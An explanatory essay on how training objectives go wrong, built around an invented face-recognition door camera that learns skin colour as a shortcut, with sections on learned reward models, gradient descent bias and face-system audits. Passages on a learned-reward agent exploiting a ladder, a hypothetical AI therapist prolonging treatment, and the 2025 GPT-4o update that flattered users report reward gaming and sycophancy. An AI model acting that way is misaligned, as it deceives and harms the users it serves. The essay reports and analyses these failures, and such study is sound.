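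For the door, this suggests training the camera with the ordinary loss, then opening the door only when the camera gives at least a 99% probability that the visitor is on the staff. The camera would learn from the photographs, and the firm's preference would affect only the threshold. This would not help if the camera has learned to rely on skin colour, because it can then give a wrong answer a probability of 99%.

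### Rewards learned from people's choices

Few people could write a rule for scoring conversations, but most can say which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore often collect these preferences and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the main system to score well on the reward model. Rudner and Toner describe an early success in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people compared pairs of videos several hundred times, each time picking the one that looked more like a backflip.

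The usual way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, it is 73%. Training infers the rewards from people's choices. If people prefer A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the reward model fits them best by scoring A about 1 point above B. The loss on a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so at those scores it is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. Rewards of 102 and 101 would fit just as well, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

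A system that learns its objective from people's choices may assume that they choose things for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when that assumption is false. For example, Alice might choose vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys them, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that learns "Alice likes vegetables" will cook more of them, when it might have looked for a healthier ice cream.

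The main example has three places, which one can picture as the ground, a ladder and a key. The ground is worth 0 per step, the ladder −1 because climbing is unpleasant, and the key 20. An agent on the ground that tries to move reaches the ladder with a probability of, say, 1 in 100 per step. From the ladder it can stay or go on to the key, and after the key it returns to the ground. The agent does best by repeating this round, which takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

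Now suppose people compare single moves from the same place and judge each move by where it leads. They will favour the ladder over the ground, because the key is one step from the ladder. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough such comparisons, connecting all the places, the Bradley–Terry method recovers each place's *value*, the reward expected from there on, instead of its reward. If the ground is set to 0, the ladder has a value of about 18.6 and the key 19.8.

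An agent that maximises these learned rewards will climb the ladder and stay there, because staying earns 18.6 per step under the learned reward. Going round and round would earn less than 0.4 per step, since the agent would spend nearly all its time on the ground. Under the true reward, staying on the ladder earns −1 per step forever, which is the worst possible result. The people who supplied the comparisons made no mistakes, as getting onto the ladder really was a good move.

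Even a slight confusion of reward with value can make staying on the ladder score higher than going round. If the ground and the key have their correct rewards but the ladder is credited with 1 point, a twentieth of what the key is worth, staying on the ladder earns 1 per step and going round earns 0.21. Marklund and colleagues prove that any given degree of mixing reward with value leads to the worst result if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

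Marklund and colleagues prove the catastrophic result only for this three-place example, though they expect it wherever the real prize is hard to revisit and a poor but promising place is easy to stay in. Something similar happened when researchers used a reward learned from people to train an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder that it had to use on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns from transcripts of professionals treating obsessive hand-washing, in which patients start by resisting the urge for a minute and build up to longer periods. The system might keep asking for one-minute exercises indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward.

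Rewarding steps towards a goal can greatly speed up learning, and researchers have known since 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. But the method requires the developer to know which part of the reward is for the goal and which is for the steps towards it, and people's choices do not contain that information.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of how a training objective went wrong in a widely used product.

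OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is sensible to include because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

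This can happen without anyone wanting flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 10 on the main signal and 2 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 9.2 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Only the weighting has changed, and each signal still measures something the company cares about.

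The update also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't be certain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The same kind of proxy then misled the people checking the model. It generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a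 release even when its metrics are good.

### What a written specification adds

OpenAI had already explicitly discouraged flattery in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution.

Documents like these can express far more than a label or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can, including reasons, exceptions and which of two conflicting aims comes first. They also set the target in advance. Because the Model Spec discouraged flattery before the April 2025 update, outsiders could see that the update had missed OpenAI's own target and that OpenAI had not just changed the target.

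But gradient descent cannot directly minimise how far a model departs from a document, so someone first has to turn the text into a training signal. Developers can write sample answers that follow the document, or ask people or another model to grade answers against it. They can also train the model on the document itself and on the reasons behind it. Each method brings back the substitutions in the door camera's table. The samples cover only some situations, the graders interpret "don't flatter" in their own way, and their grades are combined into one total with everything else the company rewards.

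OpenAI says it starts from the Model Spec's principles and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models how to apply them. In April 2025, training on one of those signals probably taught a model the opposite of what the Model Spec prescribed. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it also needs strong tests of whether a model meets them.

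## Why training can pick skin colour instead of faces

Even with correct labels and a sensible loss function, training can produce a camera that detects skin colour instead of faces. A model with only two weights is enough to explain why, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

### The first step of training

Let y be the label on a photograph, +1 for "admit" and −1 for "refuse". The model receives two numbers for each photograph. Face structure, s, represents whatever in a face's shape identifies someone on the roster, and it always equals y. Skin colour, c, is +1 for light and −1 for dark, and it equals y with probability p. If p is 1, all the staff in the photographs are light-skinned and all the strangers are dark-skinned. If p is 0.95, one photograph in twenty shows a dark-skinned employee or a light-skinned stranger.

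Skin covers much of a face in a fairly even tone, so suppose that colour is the stronger signal in the pixels and the model sees 3c and 1s. It multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_c × 3c + w_s × s

The door opens if the score is positive. The loss on one photograph is ln(1 + e^(−y × score)), which makes this a *logistic regression*. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) treats logistic regression as the simplest neural network, one with a single neuron. The task is also much easier than a real one, because the model is given face structure as a number that is always correct.

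Both weights start at zero, and the first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times its input. For structure, that average is 1. For colour, photographs that fit the pattern contribute +3 and exceptions contribute −3, so the average is 3(2p − 1). With p = 1, the colour weight becomes three times the structure weight. The colour signal is also three times as strong, so colour contributes nine times as much to the score as structure. With p = 0.95, it contributes 3 × 3 × 0.9 = 8.1 times as much.

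Here is what the camera does after that first step with p = 0.95, counting the contribution of structure as 1.

| Visitor | From colour | From structure | Score | Door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-skinned employee | +8.1 | +1 | +9.1 | Opens |
| Dark-skinned stranger | −8.1 | −1 | −9.1 | Stays shut |
| Dark-skinned employee | −8.1 | +1 | −7.1 | Stays shut (wrong) |
| Light-skinned stranger | +8.1 | −1 | +7.1 | Opens (wrong) |

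The camera is wrong about everyone whose skin colour and face structure point to different answers. Such people appear in only 5% of the training photographs, so its accuracy there is 95%. In a city where skin colour is unrelated to who works at the firm, they make up half the visitors, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A camera that used only face structure would be right about everyone in both cases.

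Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same model, with cows on grass and camels on sand in place of staff and strangers. They made the intended cue perfectly reliable and easy to learn, but the model trained by gradient descent still relied on the background at first. Earlier explanations had been based on the assumption that the intended cue was unreliable or hard to learn.

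### What longer training does

With p = 1, later steps never correct the first. Multiplying the two inputs of any photograph by its label gives 3 and 1, so every photograph pushes the weights in the same direction. The ratio of contributions is 9 to 1 after the first step and never changes. The loss keeps falling towards zero, and accuracy on the training photographs is perfect throughout.

When p = 0.95, the few exceptions eventually lower the weight on colour as strongly as the many ordinary photographs raise it. This happens because a photograph that the model gets right with a high score has almost no effect on the weights, while one that it gets badly wrong keeps nearly its full effect. The table shows the model during training with steps of size 0.1.

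| Steps | Contribution of colour | Contribution of structure | Accuracy on the training photographs | Accuracy where colour is unrelated to the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 95% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 95% | 50% |
| 250 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 100% | 100% |

Facial structure overtakes skin colour after roughly 230 training steps. Accuracy stays at 95% until then, so an installer who stopped training when accuracy stopped improving would mount a camera that relies on skin colour. If one example in a hundred is an exception, instead of one in twenty, structure takes more than five times as long to overtake colour.

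Colour's contribution settles at about 1.47, while structure's grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps. After 50 million steps, colour would still contribute a tenth as much as structure. This is an instance of a theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). If a straight boundary can separate the two labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. In general, it converges only logarithmically. The maximum-margin boundary ignores colour if the photographs include exceptions, and has the 9-to-1 ratio if they don't.

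The remaining reliance on colour can still do harm. If the firm installs a lamp that triples the colour signal, the camera trained for 1,000 steps gets 4.6 from colour and 3.6 from structure, and it locks out dark-skinned staff again.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether this slow unlearning also affects neural networks. They made two copies of each image in a set and added a marker that agreed with the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. The duplicates contained nothing new, but networks trained on this larger set relied more on the marker than networks trained on the balanced one.

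On real images, even endless training may not stop a model from relying on colour. The two-weight model treats every face as equally clear, but some faces are harder to recognise than others, and a model generally needs larger weights to sort a big collection by structure than a small one. If colour sorts the 95% with a small weight, structure only has to sort the few exceptions, which takes smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in such cases the maximum-margin boundary uses the shortcut, and they suggest that the same thing happens in deep networks. They added a coloured line to small photographs of objects and matched its colour to the label only during training. A standard image network lost at least 10% of its accuracy when the colour no longer matched.

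### Different rules with the same loss

With p = 1, the loss will not favour faces however long the installer trains. The table compares three weight settings that each give every training photograph a score of 6 in the right direction.

| Rule | w_c | w_s | Loss | Sum of squared weights | Score for a dark-skinned employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 2 | 0 | 0.0025 | 4 | −6 |
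| Structure only | 0 | 6 | 0.0025 | 36 | +6 |
| Gradient descent's mixture | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.0025 | 3.6 | −4.8 |

All three have the same loss. Gradient descent arrives at the mixture because it reaches a given score with the smallest weights, even though nobody specified that the weights should be small. Soudry and colleagues stress that this tendency is specific to gradient descent and that other algorithms have different ones. Adam, a popular variant, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so here it would increase both weights equally, and colour would contribute three times as much as structure. An algorithm that always adjusts whichever single weight lowers the loss fastest would use colour alone.

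How the picture reaches the model matters just as much. If a filter on the camera weakened the colour signal from 3 to 1/3, ordinary gradient descent would give a ratio of 1 to 9, and the door would rely on faces. The labels and the loss function would be unchanged.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure includes the choice of model, the data and the usual test on examples held back from training. If that test is the only check, the procedure will return one of these models more or less arbitrarily, even when another of them is better.

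One of their examples comes from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks of data equally well, but in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. More precise counts from those weeks would not show which forecast is right.

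To look for the problem in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the *random seed*, which sets things such as the starting parameters. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do best on the altered ones.

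D'Amour and colleagues did the same with ten copies of a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. This was unlikely to be pure chance for one darker skin type, which had 798 test images, but chance could explain the variation for the others. The researchers call these results exploratory. They got a clearer result from 100 versions of a language model trained to judge how similar two sentences are, which all did about equally well on the standard test. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

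Some failures of this sort are not underspecification. Another classifier for skin lesions relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, which may have been based partly on things the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the test set. The firm's camera could switch from colour to faces without losing accuracy, which is encouraging, but it also means that results on the test set would not reveal the need to switch.

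### Photographs in which every cue works

The calculation assumed that colour is the stronger signal. Experiments can test whether real networks behave as if it were, and one such experiment used photographs of faces.

Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a network relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one people meant it to use. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of recognising a car by the highway behind it. Often the shortcut predicts the label in the training data better than the intended cue does, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the data and how much from the learner.

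Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, removed that difficulty by making several cues equally good predictors of the label. They borrowed the idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards that can be grouped by colour, shape or number. In a simple version, every training picture with label 1 might show a small red triangle, and every picture with label 2 a large blue square. A network could learn the labels perfectly from size, colour or shape. The researchers then tested it on pictures that mixed the cues, such as a small blue triangle. If the network answered 2, it was using colour.

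They ran this test with simple drawn shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained networks of three quite different designs, ten times each from different random starting points. All three designs relied on colour far more than on any other cue, and their answers on the mixed pictures matched the colour close to 100% of the time. In two of the designs, the answers matched each of the other cues only a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

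For the faces, the researchers used UTKFace, a public collection of 33,488 photographs annotated with age, gender and one of five ethnic categories. They kept two groups for each attribute and trained only on photographs in which all three attributes went together. For example, every photograph with label 1 might show a young white man and every photograph with label 2 an old Black woman. Networks of all three designs relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. When the researchers left ethnicity out of the matched attributes, the networks relied most on gender.

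Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks "are drawn to utilizing skin color". That goes a little further than their data, because the annotation was for ethnicity, which also goes with other visible features, and they did not vary skin tone on its own. The result was also less extreme than for the drawn shapes. None of the three attributes alone explained the networks' perfect accuracy on photographs where all of them agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had annotated. The person's identity was not one of the cues, as it would be at the door. Still, the study is close to direct evidence for the first half of the camera's story, that when ethnicity and other facial attributes predict a label equally well, ordinary networks lean towards ethnicity. Audits of commercial face systems instead measure how often finished products make mistakes about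 different people.

The order of the cues barely changed with the random seed, whereas D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between seeds. Both findings can be true, because almost every run may use the same cue if it is much easier to learn than the rest, while the seed may determine which cue a run uses if several are about equally easy.

### Why simple cues win

The usual explanation for the order is the *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network of one type that could learn to label it with less than 1% error.

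| Cue | Parameters needed |
| --- | --- |
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This matches the order in which the networks relied on the cues. But the researchers made these estimates only for the drawn shapes, so it is an extrapolation to say that networks use ethnicity because it is simple.

They connect the pattern to earlier theoretical work on networks whose parameters are set at random. The probability of getting a particular function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. If a were 1, the upper bound would be about a thousand times lower for a rule that takes ten more bits to describe. A colour rule is shorter to describe than a shape rule, so it should take up far more of the parameter space, and training would be more likely to arrive at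 it.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for signs of this by training networks to use a particular cue, disturbing their parameters and training them again on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that used shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour. The results did not fully match the theory, because networks that used shape withstood larger disturbances than those that used size, even though size was the simpler cue and the undisturbed networks relied on it more.

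The simplicity bias is also a large part of why neural networks work. A network with millions of parameters could memorise its training photographs and be useless on new ones. Simple rules tend to carry over to new pictures of the same kind, but they do harm when the rule was a shortcut and the new pictures are different.

A recent theory describes when more data helps. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. For N photographs, the total is

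cost = (bits for the rule) + N × (bits of correction per photograph)

Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the face rule takes 10,000 (both numbers are invented). With p = 0.95, the colour rule also needs about 0.29 bits of correction per photograph, and the face rule needs none. The colour rule therefore uses fewer bits in total up to about 35,000 photographs, and the face rule uses fewer after that. If one photograph in a hundred is an exception, the changeover comes at about 120,000 photographs. If there are no exceptions, the colour rule needs no correction, so it uses fewer bits however many photographs the installer takes.

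Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, training networks to decide whether each digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's shape was a reliable cue, while its colour was unreliable. With more training images, the networks shifted from one cue to the other, much as the theory predicted.

More data did not always help. Every image also carried a small watermark that could predict the label well in the training data but not elsewhere. A network had to memorise many different watermarks to use them, which was only worthwhile with a large training set. The camera might similarly learn to use faint patterns that its sensor left in each day's photographs. In such a case, the simplicity bias protects against a bad cue, and a smaller collection can produce a more robust camera. The theory assumes a learner that compresses perfectly, so it predicts the direction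 of these changes better than the exact number of photographs at which they occur.

Models also learn simple cues sooner. In the two-weight model with p = 1, once the score has reached 6, each photograph changes the weights only about 1/200 as much as it did at the start. By then most of the score comes from colour, and little error is left for the model to learn about faces from. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in deep networks. They learned from a few coarse features even though the many fine-grained ones predicted the labels better, and the gradients from the coarse features "starve" those from the fine ones.

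### Strong signals against reliable ones

A model can also learn to rely on a less reliable cue because it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A cue may be more available because its signal is strong or takes up many pixels, for example. In the door camera, structure is more predictive when p is 0.95, but colour is more available.

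Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features. The intended feature gave the right label 90% of the time. They varied how often the shortcut feature was right, up to the same 90%, and how strong its signal was, up to many times that of the intended feature. Because the two features together predict the label better than either does alone, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore calculated how much such a classifier would rely on the shortcut and counted only reliance beyond that as bias.

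Linear models, which only multiply and add, showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units between input and output was enough to create a bias. In one test with deeper networks, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it too much, and those with more layers did so more. When the signal was strong enough, networks used the less reliable feature more than the reliable one.

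This is consistent with the door calculation, even though the linear model there relied on colour because of its strong signal. With p = 0.95, that model corrected itself after enough steps. For a linear model, a strong signal mainly affects how fast it learns, as long as the data contain enough exceptions to show which cue is better. With p = 1 there are no exceptions, so the strength of the signal permanently determines which cue the model relies on. Hermann and colleagues' non-linear networks were still biased at the end of training, even though the data contained plenty of exceptions.

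They also give a mathematical argument for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If two features are equally predictive, a linear network's sensitivity to them does not depend on which is more available, but a network with the common ReLU units is always more sensitive to the more available one. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity. The proof therefore supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size.

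The experiments with images are more useful for judging a camera. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less reliable. They then used photographs in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The bird itself indicated the right label 99% of the time, but the network depended on the background far more than an ideal classifier would. When the researchers removed patches of the background or its colour, the network classified more birds correctly in photographs where the bird didn't match the background.

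A picture of a face at a door is similar to these pictures. Skin tone is visible across most of the face, while the details that distinguish people, such as the distance between the eyes, take up few pixels and require the network to compare different parts of the picture. Skin tone is therefore the more available cue, though Hermann and colleagues did not test it.

### Changing the learner instead of the data

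If a learner's biases decide between rules with the same loss, a learner with different biases should settle on a different rule. One of the best-known demonstrations of simplicity bias long seemed to suggest that this would be hard to achieve. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts how Shah and colleagues trained networks on joined pairs of pictures in 2020. Label 1 was a handwritten 0 next to a photograph of a car, and label 2 was a handwritten 1 next to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. They tried larger networks, combinations of several networks and various changes to the training, but every network relied on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change the answers. The 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles.

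In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the network's *activation function*, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Earlier work had suggested that ReLU is a major source of the simplicity bias, so the researchers used a computer to search for alternatives. They described each candidate function by its values at about 50 points, trained a fresh network with it, tested the network on separate images and adjusted the function based on the results.

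They used pictures similar to those of Shah and colleagues, with ten labels, and either half of a training picture was again enough to give the right answer. A network with ReLU relied on the digits. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. The researchers then searched for one activation function that would favour the photographs and another that would favour the digits, and networks with each function relied more on the intended half. Both sets of networks had the same ambiguous training pictures and loss function.

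This is strong evidence that the learner's design, not just the data, determines which cue a network uses. But changing the design has limits as a remedy. The networks that favoured photographs still did worse on them than a network trained on pictures in which only the photograph gave the answer. With enough training, they went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the researchers had to stop early. For ordinary image classification, the search found almost no improvement over ReLU, which suggests that the usual simplicity bias already works well for such tasks.

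The search also needed information that was not in the training pictures. To find a function that favoured photographs, Teney and colleagues had to check each candidate on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. For the door camera, the equivalent images would show dark-skinned employees and light-skinned strangers, and an installer who had them could have put them in the training set.

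## What tests of real face systems show

An installer also needs photographs of dark-skinned employees and light-skinned strangers to test a finished camera. Suppose that in this test the door often stays shut for dark-skinned staff. The camera may be relying on skin colour, but other faults would give the same result.

### Three faults with one symptom

| Fault | Why the door stays shut for a dark-skinned engineer | How to recognise it |
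| --- | --- | --- |
| The model uses skin colour as its cue | It treats dark skin as a sign of a stranger | Her score changes when only the skin in her picture changes |
| The model saw too few faces like hers | It learned to measure light-skinned faces better than dark-skinned ones | Errors persist with excellent photographs, and the model also confuses her with other dark-skinned people |
| The camera records her skin badly | The picture is too dark to show her features | Errors disappear with better lighting |

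Each fault needs a different repair. A lamp may be enough to fix an underexposed picture, but in the two-weight model, a lamp that strengthened the colour signal made the camera lock out dark-skinned staff again.

Commercial face recognition also works differently from the invented camera, which learned "admit" and "refuse" directly. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual design. The system turns each face into a list of numbers, called a *template*, and compares the camera's template with one from a stored photograph. If their similarity score reaches a threshold the owner has chosen, the system treats the two faces as the same person's.

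A network that has to tell apart many people of the same skin colour can't do it by skin colour alone, though it might use it as one cue among several. It can make two kinds of error. A *false match* treats two people as one, which lets a stranger in at the door. A *missed match* fails to connect two photographs of one person, which locks out an employee.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of commercial face software, examined a different task, labelling faces as male or female. The usual test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so high average accuracy could hide poor results for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin type, with similar pose, lighting and expression throughout. All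 three commercial classifiers they tested were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for any other group.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, looked for the cause. Most of the team worked at IBM, which made one of the three classifiers. They assembled a very similar set of 1,204 photographs and tested the version of IBM's classifier available in August 2018. These were its error rates.

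| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark-skinned | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| Light-skinned | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Skin colour could still be the cause of the errors, even though the error rate for dark-skinned men is low. A classifier that used dark skin as a sign of being male would be right about these men and wrong about many dark-skinned women.

### Changing only the skin

A *counterfactual test* can check for such a shortcut by showing what the model would have answered if one thing about the picture had been different.

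1. Take a photograph and record the model's score.
2. Make a copy in which the skin is lighter or darker and everything else is the same.
3. Record the score for the copy and subtract the original score.
4. Repeat this for many people, and look at how far the scores move and how many decisions change.

The two-weight camera would fail this test. After one step of training, it gave a dark-skinned employee a score of −7.1. Changing only her skin colour raises the score to +9.1, and the door opens. If the camera used only face structure, her score would not change.

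With real photographs, the hard part is making the copy. Muthukumar and colleagues separated each picture's brightness from its colour and found that light and dark skin in their photographs differed almost entirely in brightness. They then changed the brightness in two ways. The simpler method shifted the skin's most common brightness up or down. The slower one matched the whole distribution of skin brightness to that of a lighter or darker face, which looked more realistic. IBM's classifier scored each picture from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with the dividing line at 0.5.

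| Edit | Method | Scores that moved by 0.1 or less | Decisions that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighten 212 dark-skinned women | Simple shift | 86.6% | 5 became correct |
| Lighten 212 dark-skinned women | Realistic | 76.6% | 9 became correct |
| Darken 296 light-skinned women | Simple shift | 96.3% | 0 became wrong |
| Darken 296 light-skinned women | Realistic | 92.1% | 2 became wrong |

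Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is a little too strong. The realistic edit corrected the classifier's answer for only nine of the 212 dark-skinned women, but that was about a quarter of the roughly 35 it had misclassified. Most of the gap must still come from something else, because nine more correct answers would raise accuracy for dark-skinned women only from 82.5% to about 87%, compared with 98.5% for light-skinned women.

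Hair length was an obvious possible explanation for the gap. The classifier got 92% of long-haired dark-skinned women right but only 75% of those with short hair, and short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women in the collection. The researchers could not convincingly edit hairstyles, so they trained two other classifiers and gave them pictures cropped to exclude the hair. The gap remained, with one of these classifiers getting 66% of dark-skinned women right and 81% of light-skinned women.

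They then trained a network on photographs of celebrities and searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough for the network to answer "female". These parts were lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. The researchers suspect that the network learned what female celebrities of mostly European descent look like, and so would recognise African women less reliably. This is weaker evidence than the skin test, because it concerns a different network and shows what was enough for a correct answer, not what caused the wrong ones.

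The team had set out to build a classifier that ignored skin colour, expecting this to make it equally accurate for everyone. Their results suggested that ignoring skin colour would help little, and they recommended more varied training photographs instead.

### A test in which skin colour did matter

Five years later, Thong, Joniak and Xiang ran a similar test in *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) and found clear effects. They measured skin colour in two dimensions, from light to dark and from red to yellow, and edited 30,000 photographs of celebrities along each. They gave the pictures to three commercial systems and one publicly available model. The table shows how often each labelled men correctly.

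| System | Skin tone unchanged | Lighter | Darker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 94.8% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Microsoft | 95.8% | 92.6% | 97.7% |
| Clarifai | 85.9% | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| FairFace (public model) | 92.9% | 87.6% | 96.6% |

Lightening the skin made every system label more of the men as women. Accuracy for women rose, but by less than accuracy for men fell. Making the skin redder had little effect on gender labels but a large effect on smile labels. Microsoft's system labelled more unsmiling people as smiling, and its accuracy for unsmiling people fell from 80.8% to 69.8%.

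The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, lightening the skin moved answers towards "female" by similar amounts. The realistic edit changed the decision for about 4% of the dark-skinned women in the 2018 study, and Amazon's accuracy for men fell by about 4 percentage points in the 2023 study. But Muthukumar and colleagues asked whether skin tone explained a 16-point gap, and a 4-point effect explains only part of that, while Thong and colleagues asked whether skin colour had any effect. The systems and the people in the photographs also differed.

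The difference may also come from the editing tools. Thong and colleagues used one network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers and a second to redraw the face from those numbers. They found the direction in which the numbers change as skin gets lighter, moved each face's numbers along it and redrew the face. The resulting pictures are realistic, but the direction can include other features that are more common with light skin in the training photographs. For example, if light-skinned people in those photographs wore more makeup, the tool might add makeup as it lightened the skin, and a classifier that responded to the makeup would appear to respond to the skin.

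Redrawing also altered some backgrounds and the direction of some people's gaze. Thong and colleagues therefore compared each edited picture with a redrawn picture in which the skin was unchanged:

effect = score(redrawn with lighter skin) − score(redrawn with the same skin)

This removes the changes that redrawing makes to both pictures, but not the other changes that come with the lighter skin. Muthukumar and colleagues had avoided such tools because the tools learn from unrepresentative celebrity photographs and do not change one attribute alone. Their method is less likely to alter a face's features, but it produces less natural pictures. It also changes only brightness, so they could not have found the effect of redness with it.

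Even a perfect edit could miss a fault, because a camera could be unaffected by skin colour and still fail to recognise the engineer if it had learned too little about faces like hers. In a system that compares two photographs, a difference in skin colour is also some evidence that they show different people, so a lower similarity score after the edit would be a fault only if it were low enough to lock her out.

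### NIST's figures for false matches

NIST is the main official tester of face recognition. In 2019 it tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs, according to its announcement, *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) reported that the accuracy of most of the algorithms varied between demographic groups.

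NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page about its continuing tests with results updated in March 2025, distinguishes two faults that look alike in use. Missed matches depend strongly on picture quality. Their causes include too little light on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Differences in false matches appear even with excellent photographs. They can arise when the training data contain too few people from a group, which leads the algorithm to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group.

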